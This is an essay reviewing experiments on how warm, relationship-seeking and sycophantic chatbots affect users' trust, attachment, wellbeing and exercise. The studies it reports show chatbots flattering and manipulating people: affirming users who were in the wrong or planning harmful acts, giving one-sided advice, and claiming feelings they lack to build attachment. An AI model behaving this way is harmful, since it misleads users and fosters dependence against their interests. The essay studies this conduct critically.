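People may find investment advice much harder to check than a fact they can look up. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had participants play an investor described in a short text, such as a cautious person who wants a steady income. An AI adviser running on a small Llama model asked about their preferences and then discussed four companies with them. Participants ranked the companies, and the researchers compared each ranking with a financial expert's.

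In the part of the study on personality, 31 people each tried an extroverted adviser and a conscientious one. Their rankings had an average correlation with the expert's of .12 after they talked to the extroverted adviser and .26 after they talked to the conscientious one. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser for such decisions (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

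There is only weak evidence for the claim in the paper's summary that people also had more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser, despite its worse advice. Among all participants, emotional trust was nearly the same for both advisers (5.15 against 5.04), and so was trust in their competence. Emotional trust differed significantly only among people whose preferences both advisers had mostly understood. The researchers report no significance test for the difference in rankings, and with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

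The extroverted adviser also differed from the other one in more than warmth. Its instructions made it outgoing and agreeable but low in conscientiousness, and it dwelt on the attractions of each company while overlooking serious drawbacks. People who followed it may have been responding to its manner, its one-sided content or both. An adviser told to be warm and thorough might have guided people as well as the conscientious one did.

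The other part of the study gives a better reason to worry. In it, 29 people compared an adviser that used their stated preferences with one that did not. When the first adviser had understood those preferences, people's rankings of companies correlated with the expert's at .48, against .11 with the second adviser. But participants rated the two advisers about the same. When the first adviser had misunderstood the preferences, the correlation was −.23, so people tended to favour the wrong companies. Users who can't judge the advice may have to rely mostly on the adviser's manner.

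### Tone and agreement tested separately

Neither experiment can show whether warmth has the same effect as telling people what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested the two separately. The study is about personal advice, especially on quarrels, so following the chatbot means accepting its verdict on who was at fault.

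The researchers first compared 11 models with people and report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often. The gap is clearer in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 per cent of the time. The models averaged about 87 per cent, which is 48 points higher and more than twice as often. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models.

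The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one post, someone asked about leaving rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". The models endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions. The 49 per cent in the headline result seems to be the average of the three figures (48, 51 and 47).

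For general advice and harmful actions, the researchers calculated these rates using only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 general questions. When the researchers included the other replies, the models still endorsed far more than people did. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Strangers on Reddit may also be harsher than a friend would be. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) describes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a similar objection. The researchers replied that no single human comparison is perfect, because people use AI in so many roles.

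They then ran three experiments in which a chatbot either approved of what a person had done in a quarrel or criticised it. This table shows how much the approving replies changed people's ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical ones:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
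| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The first experiment matters most for warmth. Participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit, then read a single reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, the preprint of the same title) varied the tone by having GPT-4o rewrite each reply to keep its content but sound casual and intimate, like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". Each person read one of the four combinations of tone and verdict, assigned at random.

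The chatbot's agreement had a large effect on how right people felt and on their willingness to make amends. Its tone had no significant effect on either, and did not significantly change the effect of agreement. People were misled about as much when told "you were right" in a machine-like tone as in a friendly one. In their reply to Meng, the researchers wrote that a warm, human-like style "does not account for the observed effects".

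The experiment can't rule out a small effect of warmth. The estimate of how much agreement made people feel they were in the right has a margin of error of about a third of a point, and the estimate for tone should be about as precise. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of tone of about a third of a point, but not one close to the two-point effect of agreement.

The experiment found no sign that people were readier to apologise after reading a friendly criticism than a neutral one, which also counts against the hope that warmth makes criticism easier to accept. However, warmth had little chance to make a difference in a single reply about an imaginary quarrel, because nobody was upset about a real event or had time to form a bond with the chatbot.

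In the live experiment, people discussed a quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The effects of agreement were smaller than in the imagined quarrels but in the same direction. This experiment did not vary tone, so it can't show whether warmth matters more when the quarrel is real.

Most of these outcomes are feelings and intentions, but participants also wrote letters to the other person in a quarrel, which come closer to behaviour. After critical replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault in the letter, compared with 50 per cent after approving ones. All the experiments compared approval with criticism and left out neutral replies, because people often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler rather than approval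 making them more stubborn.

People also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the tone and live experiments, they rated its competence 6 to 8 per cent higher and its moral character 6 to 9 per cent higher than the critical chatbot's. They were also 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Warmth by itself did not significantly change any of these ratings. The only significant result involving tone was that warmth raised the moral trustworthiness of critical replies more than that of approving ones. This fits the idea that a kind manner makes a critic seem better-intentioned, but the result only just reached significance.

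In the experiment with labels, people gave a reply lower ratings for trust and quality when they thought an AI had written it, but the label did not significantly change how much the verdict influenced them. An assistant that users say they distrust may still change their minds, so questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

These experiments were all brief. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not involved, told Scientific American that models tend to become more sycophantic in longer conversations (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). Longer trials would be needed to test whether users also come to rely on them more over several weeks.

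### When warmth does not increase trust

Too much friendliness can make agreement less convincing. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) also varied tone and agreement separately. Its 224 participants each talked to a chatbot about self-driving cars for about six minutes. The chatbot's tone was either neutral or complimentary, and it either shifted towards the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides.

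| Average rating of authenticity (1 to 7) | Shifts towards the user | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The complimentary chatbot seemed more authentic when it stayed balanced, while the neutral one seemed more authentic when it shifted to agree with the user. Many people who got both compliments and agreement were suspicious, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". When the tone was neutral, some took the chatbot's agreement as a sign that they had argued well. "People can often recognize excessive flattery," Sun says in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), but agreement without flattery is harder to detect. A developer who toned down a sycophantic assistant's compliments without getting it to disagree more might therefore make the problem worse.

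The evidence for this is modest. Participants rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 against 4.81 on a seven-point scale). The instructions for the complimentary tone also included "You're absolutely right!" as a sample phrase, so even the balanced version may have agreed with people more when it was complimentary. People's opinions about self-driving cars did not change significantly overall.

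Compliments also gave people a stronger sense of dealing with a social being, and people who felt this tended to trust the chatbot more. The same friendly wording can apparently make a chatbot seem both more sociable and less sincere, which may help explain why studies that measure only overall trust get mixed results.

Results from other studies are mixed. Xiao and colleagues (2024), as cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that warmth made chatbots seem less risky but did not make people more accepting of them. The empathic chatbots that collected personal data did not clearly increase trust, while the relational chatbot shown to adolescents increased it slightly. Overall, these studies don't show that a warm tone alone reliably increases trust, and agreement has had much larger effects on people's judgements.

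### How two small effects combine

Even a modest effect of warmth on agreement could matter if the warm assistant also makes more mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone asks a neutral assistant 100 questions, gets 20 wrong answers and accepts 8 of them (40 per cent).

A warm assistant gives 27 wrong answers to the same questions. The 7 extra errors are close to the average increase for the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained. Warmth also doubles the person's odds of accepting a wrong answer, roughly as in the verification experiment, so the person accepts 57 per cent of them, or about 15. Either change alone would raise the number of accepted wrong answers from 8 to about 11. Together they nearly double it, because the higher acceptance rate applies to the extra errors as well as the original ones.

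Yazan and colleagues did not test whether warmth changes how often people accept right answers. Suppose the person accepts 70 per cent of the neutral assistant's right answers. Warmth might leave that share unchanged, or it might double the odds of acceptance here too and raise the share to 82 per cent.

| Answers accepted, out of 100 questions | Neutral assistant | Warm assistant, more agreement only when wrong | Warm assistant, more agreement with every answer |
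|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Right answers | 56 | 51 | 60 |

If warmth increases agreement only with wrong answers, the person is worse off on both counts. If it increases agreement with every answer, the person accepts 4 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones.

The total depends heavily on the size of the effect on agreement. The person would accept about 11 of the warm assistant's 27 wrong answers at the lower end of the verification experiment's confidence interval, and about 20 at the upper end.

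## Month-long trials on attachment, dependence and wellbeing

To test whether people get bored with a warm assistant or attached to it, researchers have paid them to talk to an assigned chatbot for several weeks, then measured how attached they had become and how they felt. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one of the largest of these trials. They found that relationship-seeking assistants made people somewhat more attached but had no detectable effect on their mental health or social lives.

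### How the steering vector sets a dose

For the trial, Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one assistant that differed, as far as possible, only in how hard they tried to build a bond. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers trained a separate list of numbers to add to the activations at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B. They assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a message with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. Training adjusted the list until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

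That list is the steering vector, *v*. Steering replaces the model's ordinary activations at that layer, *a*, with *a* + λ*v*, where λ (lambda) is the dose. At λ = 0.5 the researchers add half of the vector, and at λ = −1 they subtract all of it.

Doubling λ might not double the behaviour, so the researchers had 297 people rate conversations at different values of λ. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ, and the replies stayed coherent. Written instructions gave less control. Raising λ by one unit increased an automatic relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, while equivalent changes to the instructions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet increased it by 0.78 and 1.83 points. Prompted models' scores also shifted by about four points when a simulated user asked for a different manner, while steered models' scores hardly changed.

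In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to emotional or political topics, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 91 per cent of those who began the conversations stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. They came from the same pool, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between one session and a month of them are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

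### Liking and attachment over four weeks

The main analysis compares the two relationship-seeking doses (0.5 and 1) with the two relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1). The differences below are in points on a 0 to 100 scale. For measures that people rated repeatedly, they are averages over the month.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
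| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.53 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| Reliance | +2.71 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.48 |

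People found the relationship-seeking versions more pleasant but no more helpful. On average, they rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, after a month. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 as people got used to them. That rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing. Ratings from the first session alone would have overstated the lasting difference.

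People who discussed emotional topics recorded their mood before and after each conversation. For those with a relationship-seeking AI, the improvement in mood also shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment is "separation distress," which they base on a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." This sadness is a mild version of one part of emotional dependence. Participants did not have to say that they needed the AI for comfort or could not cope without it.

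Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all doses, and slightly faster at higher ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, so the same statement then described a bigger loss. People also felt less understood as the month went on, especially at higher doses. The researchers contrast this with a deepening friendship, in which early excitement fades but mutual understanding grows.

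Questionnaires can exaggerate attachment, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing straight away. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44 per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

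The goodbye test only partly supports an effect of style. Farewells were most common when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking, but they were also fairly common at the coldest setting, and the overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was not significant. Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. At the coldest setting, 15.8 per cent of those who said goodbye felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings.

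Conversation topic affected some of these outcomes more than the AI's style did. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.61 points and comfort with disclosure by 6.66, and both gaps widened during the month. Relationship-seeking had a larger effect on feeling understood, which emotional topics raised by only 3.52 points. An assistant's manner is therefore only part of why someone might come to rely on it. A fairly plain assistant that people consult about their marriages may become more important to them than a charming one they use to debate tax.

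Participants noticed whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, but its memory did not make them like it more or improve their wellbeing. People whose AI had no memory rated its memory at only 33 out of 100 on average, though those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points higher than those with a relationship-avoiding one.

### The peak at a moderate dose

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and the wish for future companionship were all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1, the strongest version of the assistant.

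The researchers described this pattern with a curve of the form *b*₁λ + *b*₂λ² + *b*₃λ³, which gives the change in a rating relative to the unsteered model. For engagingness and likeability, the first coefficient was positive and the other two were negative. The first term raises the rating as the dose increases, but the other terms grow faster at high doses and eventually lower it. With made-up coefficients of 8, −3 and −6, the rating would be 2.5 points higher at λ = 0.5, 1 point lower at λ = 1, and 5 points lower at λ = −1. Because the trial used only five doses, the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

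Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at the highest setting to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that claims experiences it cannot have had, or gushes about its feelings, may put people off in a similar way. The drop also means the averages in the table understate the effect of a moderate setting, since they combine the most attractive setting with an overdone one.

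The researchers then estimated where ordinary assistants fall on this scale. GPT-4.1 scored the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, with an uncertainty range of 0.22 to 0.39. The paper describes this as close to the dose with the greatest effect, although 0.28 is about halfway between the unsteered model and the peak. Models that get similar scores from GPT-4.1 may also affect people differently.

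### Wanting more while liking less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. A gambler may feel a growing pull towards the slot machine while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild form of this pattern by fitting two straight lines to each participant's ratings over the month, one for liking (how likeable and engaging the AI was) and one for wanting (separation distress). They then grouped participants by whether each line rose or fell.

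| | Separation distress rising | Separation distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rising** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking falling** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0 per cent of people in the bottom left cell as showing signals of dependency. This share was 4.3 percentage points higher with relationship-seeking versions of the AI than with relationship-avoiding ones, or about one extra person in 23. Emotional topics raised it by the same amount compared with political ones. The share was about 9 points higher, or one extra person in 11, among people who had both a relationship-seeking AI and emotional topics than among people who had neither.

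Two effects of one in 23 add up to about one in 11.5, so the second figure is what one would expect if emotional conversations and relationship-seeking each added their own effect. It does not show that emotional conversations make relationship-seeking more dangerous.

"Dependency" is also a strong word for this pattern. The classification depends on whether a person's ratings rose or fell, and the average changes were small. Engagingness fell by only about 3 points out of 100 over the month among users of the relationship-seeking versions. Someone whose liking fell from 85 to 80 and whose sadness rose from 20 to 25 would count as showing dependency, while someone whose liking rose from 40 to 45 would not, even though the first person still likes the AI far more. Relationship-seeking versions also started with higher ratings, so novelty wearing off could make more of their users count as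 showing dependency even if style had no effect on wanting.

The wanting line is even less reliable, because it is based on four weekly answers to one question whose meaning changed in the last week. Sadness that something has ended also isn't quite the same as craving more of it, and people can feel that sadness without being dependent.

The trial therefore offers limited support for the phrase "addiction-like patterns", which appears in the summary of a talk by Gausen (2025), *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*. A diagnosis of addiction usually requires loss of control or continued use despite harm. In this trial, the researchers set the amount of use and paid participants for it, so participants could not show that they were unable to stop. Kirk and colleagues point out differences from addiction, such as people's resistance to the highest dose, and suggest that a better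 comparison may be an activity that crowds out healthier ones. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots reached a similar view. The review found that people form meaningful bonds, but that the studies did not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

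The wish for future companionship is better evidence that wanting can grow, because it concerns AI in general, not only the assistant in the study, and the analysis adjusted for what people had said before the trial. A single session had no detectable effect on this wish a month later. But the wish is still a stated intention, and the researchers did not check what participants did after the trial.

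### What else the dose changed

The vector increased relationship-seeking, which includes claims of feelings and lived experience as well as warmth. The trial didn't test a warm version without those claims, so it can't show how much of the attachment came from kindness and how much from an apparent offer of friendship.

Sycophancy also rose with the dose, from 36.9 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at λ = 1.5 in tests of the model, though participants experienced a narrower range of λ. Some people may have felt understood because the AI agreed with them. Scores on most other tests, including knowledge and reasoning, changed little within the trial's range, so the relationship-seeking versions were probably not just better or worse at answering questions.

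The table compares relationship-seeking versions of the assistant with deliberately distant ones, not with an ordinary assistant. If the distant versions made people feel less understood than usual, that would widen the gap just as extra warmth in the relationship-seeking versions would.

Talking to relationship-seeking versions for a month also changed people's beliefs about AI in general. They thought AI assistants seemed more conscious, by 11.01 points, and were more inclined to believe that AI really has feelings and awareness, by 4.93 points. A single session did not detectably change the second belief. This effect is easier to explain by the AI's claims about its inner life than by its general friendliness, although the trial did not separate the two.

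### Effects on health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into scores for emotional health and social health. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

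These unusually precise results make it unlikely that the AI's style changed the average person's health by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. Attachment didn't bring the benefits people usually get from a good relationship, but there was no sign of the average harm many people fear.

A few people could still have been badly affected. About 800 participants had one of the relationship-seeking versions. If 16 of them (2 per cent) had worsened by one standard deviation and the rest had not changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the confidence interval for emotional health. The trial recruited from the general adult population and monitored participants' welfare, so it provides little evidence about a teenager in crisis who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

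The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. However, they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was slightly better off. The researchers suggest that talking to an AI about feelings may take the place of something more useful without being harmful in itself. This interpretation depends on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies.

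### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A second month-long trial produced a result that many people have misread. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 adults use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode and conversation type:

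| Mode | Conversation type |
|---|---|
| Text, with ChatGPT's default behaviour | Open-ended: any topic |
| Neutral voice, instructed to be more professional | Personal: a daily prompt, such as what they were most grateful for |
| Engaging voice, instructed to be more expressive and responsive | Non-personal: a daily prompt, such as how historical events shaped technology |

They measured loneliness, socializing with people such as family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

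The first version of the paper appeared in March 2025. OpenAI and the Media Lab announced it in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), alongside OpenAI's own analysis of ChatGPT conversations. In this version, people who used either voice mode were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text, when daily time with the chatbot was held constant. Those advantages shrank among heavier users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations seemed to make people slightly lonelier but less dependent. These results suggested that an expressive voice protected people, at least when they used it lightly.

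The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Some later papers don't reflect the revised results. In July 2026, *The User-In-Context Framework* still reported that mode and conversation type had influenced emotional dependence.

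Holding daily time constant probably distorts the first analysis, because the conditions themselves changed how long people talked. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. For example, keen users might talk to a text chatbot for six minutes a day and everyone else for four, with the engaging voice adding two minutes for everyone. Comparing people who talked for six minutes would then match keen text users with ordinary voice users. If keen users are more likely to become dependent on any chatbot, text would look more harmful than voice even if mode made no difference.

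The link between heavy use and bad outcomes has a different weakness. The researchers randomly assigned each participant's mode and topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start removes some of the confounding. It would not account for someone whose partner left in the second week, and who therefore talked to ChatGPT for longer and felt lonelier by the fourth. The researchers also first measured emotional dependence and problematic use only after participants had spent a week with the chatbot. To test whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use.

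The same problem affects the finding that people who trusted the chatbot or saw it as a friend were more dependent on it. Trust might lead to dependence, but people who come to need a chatbot may also decide they trust it. One association from the first version fits the difference between warmth and relationship-seeking. People who thought the chatbot recognised and cared about their negative feelings socialised more with other people, while those who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it. The researchers presented these associations as leads for future experiments.

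The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. An automatic classifier labelled 47 per cent of the text chatbot's messages empathetic, compared with 43 per cent for the engaging voice and 29 per cent for the neutral one. The clearest contrast is therefore between the two voices, but these differed in intonation as well as in what they said. The engaging voice also ignored signs that users were uncomfortable or needed space in 14 per cent of its messages, compared with 3 per cent for text.

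### Three weeks of agreement

It is easier to separate agreement from tone than to separate relationship-seeking from warmth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics in which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three versions had the same instructions on tone.

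People normally preferred to ask friends and family for personal advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. People with the sycophantic version also felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. The researchers had planned to examine satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome, so this result needs repeating. People felt better after conversations with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. But sycophancy did not detectably affect their emotional wellbeing, how well they felt understood by other people, or how open they were to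 being wrong. The effects on the main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weaker social networks, which is some evidence against a much larger effect on isolated people than the average shows.

Even this study does not fully separate sycophancy from warmth. The researchers created the neutral version by having a model remove validating and affirming language from the replies. This removes unjustified agreement, but may also remove a sentence such as "That sounds exhausting, and anyone would find it hard." In one of the team's single-session experiments, people felt that the sycophantic version gave them more emotional support than the neutral one. The three-week effects could therefore come partly from participants having their feelings acknowledged.

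The three trials of style gave these results:

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Closeness to the AI | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (four weeks) | Relationship-seeking | More attachment and more wish for AI companionship | No detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues (four weeks) | Text or voice, and type of conversation | No significant effect on emotional dependence | No significant effect on loneliness |
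| Ibrahim and colleagues (three weeks) | Agreement with the user | AI closer to friends and family as a source of advice | Better feelings after conversations, but no detectable effect on emotional wellbeing and lower satisfaction with social life |

The first two trials measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about attachment. Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness at a parting, which many people might admit to. Fang and colleagues used a scale for distress and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and the average after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Few people were dependent enough for a change in style to make much difference. Kirk and colleagues also had twice as many participants, and their steering vector produced a wider range of behaviour than the two sets of voice instructions used by Fang and colleagues. Both results are possible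 if an assistant's style can make ordinary users fonder of it within a month without making many of them dependent.

### Chatbots compared with other people, or with no AI

Trials that compare chatbot styles can't show whether people would be better off doing something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with a companion chatbot or playing word games without AI. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. With so few participants, the trial could have missed modest effects.

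In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), participants spent two weeks either messaging a chatbot called Sam, messaging a randomly chosen first-year university student, or writing short journal entries. The researchers used principles from research on relationships to make Sam consistently supportive, but messaging it did not provide the same psychological benefits as messaging the student. A supportive manner alone does not seem to provide what people gain from a stranger's messages.

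Some chatbots improve wellbeing. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial at several institutions, people who used a wellbeing app called Flourish ended up 0.33 standard deviations higher than the control group on positive feelings, and their loneliness fell faster. The app's makers built it to improve wellbeing, and the trial did not vary its warmth, so the benefit may have come from the activities it offered rather than its warmth.

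The best causal evidence on how the amount of AI use affects people comes from having them stop using it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty of these services.

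Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. As in the trials of style, general wellbeing and emotional state did not change detectably. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlation with daily minutes of use in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

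These effects are small, and the trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80, compared with about $6 for one day. In the one-day group, 26 per cent dropped out, compared with 14 per cent in the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit would look larger than it was, although an analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. About 19 per cent of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they were supposed to abstain, which would tend to make the effect look smaller.

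Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 per cent of these people, and only 3.2 per cent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact by being useful, and making it colder would not necessarily restore that contact. Zhao and colleagues did not vary ChatGPT's tone, so we do not know how much warmth adds to this effect.

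## Trials and service data on seeking help and changing behaviour

Relationship-seeking assistants had no detectable effect on the average person's health in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but the trial recruited ordinary adults and gave them no particular problem to solve. An assistant's manner may matter more when someone needs to exercise more, finish a course of therapy or ask a doctor for help.

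Health researchers look at several outcomes: whether people stay with a programme, change their behaviour, get relief from symptoms, and turn to another person or a service. One can improve while another doesn't. The man with the antidepressants might talk to a kind assistant every evening for a month and feel calmer, yet still stop his tablets and never ring his doctor.

### A walking coach with and without empathy

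Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, tried to isolate the effect of empathy on exercise. They built three versions of a GPT-4o coach that talked to people over WhatsApp. Each version first asked what stopped the person from being active, then agreed a plan with them and checked in every 48 hours.

The researchers told the non-empathetic version not to express empathy. They told the standard version to be empathetic without specifying how. The empathetic version also followed a procedure based on how health professionals reply to patients. It looked for openings such as "I could have done better" and chose a suitable kind of response, most often acceptance or praise.

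Participants switched to a different version every week for six weeks, in one of three orders, so the researchers could compare each person's results across versions. They enrolled 33 people who were inactive but wanted to change. Sixteen left before trying all three versions, and the researchers excluded four more because of patchy surveys or a setup error. That left 13 people, all young and ten of them women.

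| Average over the study | Non-empathetic | Standard | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per day | 4,741 | 5,217 | 4,885 |
| Intention to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.36 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| Confidence in being able to follow it (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.26 | 4.13 |
| Usefulness of the advice (1 to 5) | 4.06 | 3.96 | 3.87 |

None of these differences is significant. Participants reported their own steps, and each average has a margin of error of about 700 steps. Li and colleagues cite a review of 19 trials in which older chatbots added an average of 735 steps a day. A study of 13 people would have had trouble detecting an effect of empathy, even one as large as the usual effect of a whole coaching programme.

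Step counts rose by about 69 with each day of the study, and the researchers found no sign that the increase depended on the version. They suggest that regular check-ins made people feel accountable. One participant felt "pressured to do something because it will ask me again", and a curt reminder might create the same pressure.

The best result for empathy was that, relative to the non-empathetic version, the empathetic one gained 0.011 points a day on both intention to follow the advice and confidence in doing so, or almost half a point over six weeks. But average intention was slightly lower with the empathetic version, so if the trend was linear, that version began about a third of a point behind and finished about a tenth ahead. Both results only just reached significance (p = .031 and .047), and the researchers tested many outcomes, so the results are weak support for the paper's conclusion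 that empathy motivates people without their noticing it.

Participants often failed to notice the difference in empathy. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the non-empathetic conversations as clearly less empathic, but some participants rated that version the most empathic of the three. One said in an interview that they "did not really care about it being empathetic". Another felt that the empathetic version was listening, which made them "a little more attuned to the suggestions". A third usually liked the empathetic version but found its reflective questions overwhelming when very stressed.

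The empathetic version may have helped people stay in the study. Of the 18 who did not finish, nine had last talked to the non-empathetic version, six to the standard one and three to the empathetic one. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five, so it justifies a larger trial but does not establish an effect.

In an earlier pilot, 21 people each tried one version in two short sessions. Eight tried the non-empathetic version, four the standard one and nine the empathetic one. The sessions were minutes apart, but participants pretended that two days had passed and they had missed their exercise goals. They generally rated the non-empathetic version more enjoyable and satisfying, and the empathetic one easier to use. The groups were too small for the ratings to prove much, but they fit the main study, in which people rated the non-empathetic version slightly higher for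 enjoyment, satisfaction and stress relief. They also fit the recruitment survey, in which the 106 respondents leaned towards a direct coach over an empathetic one.

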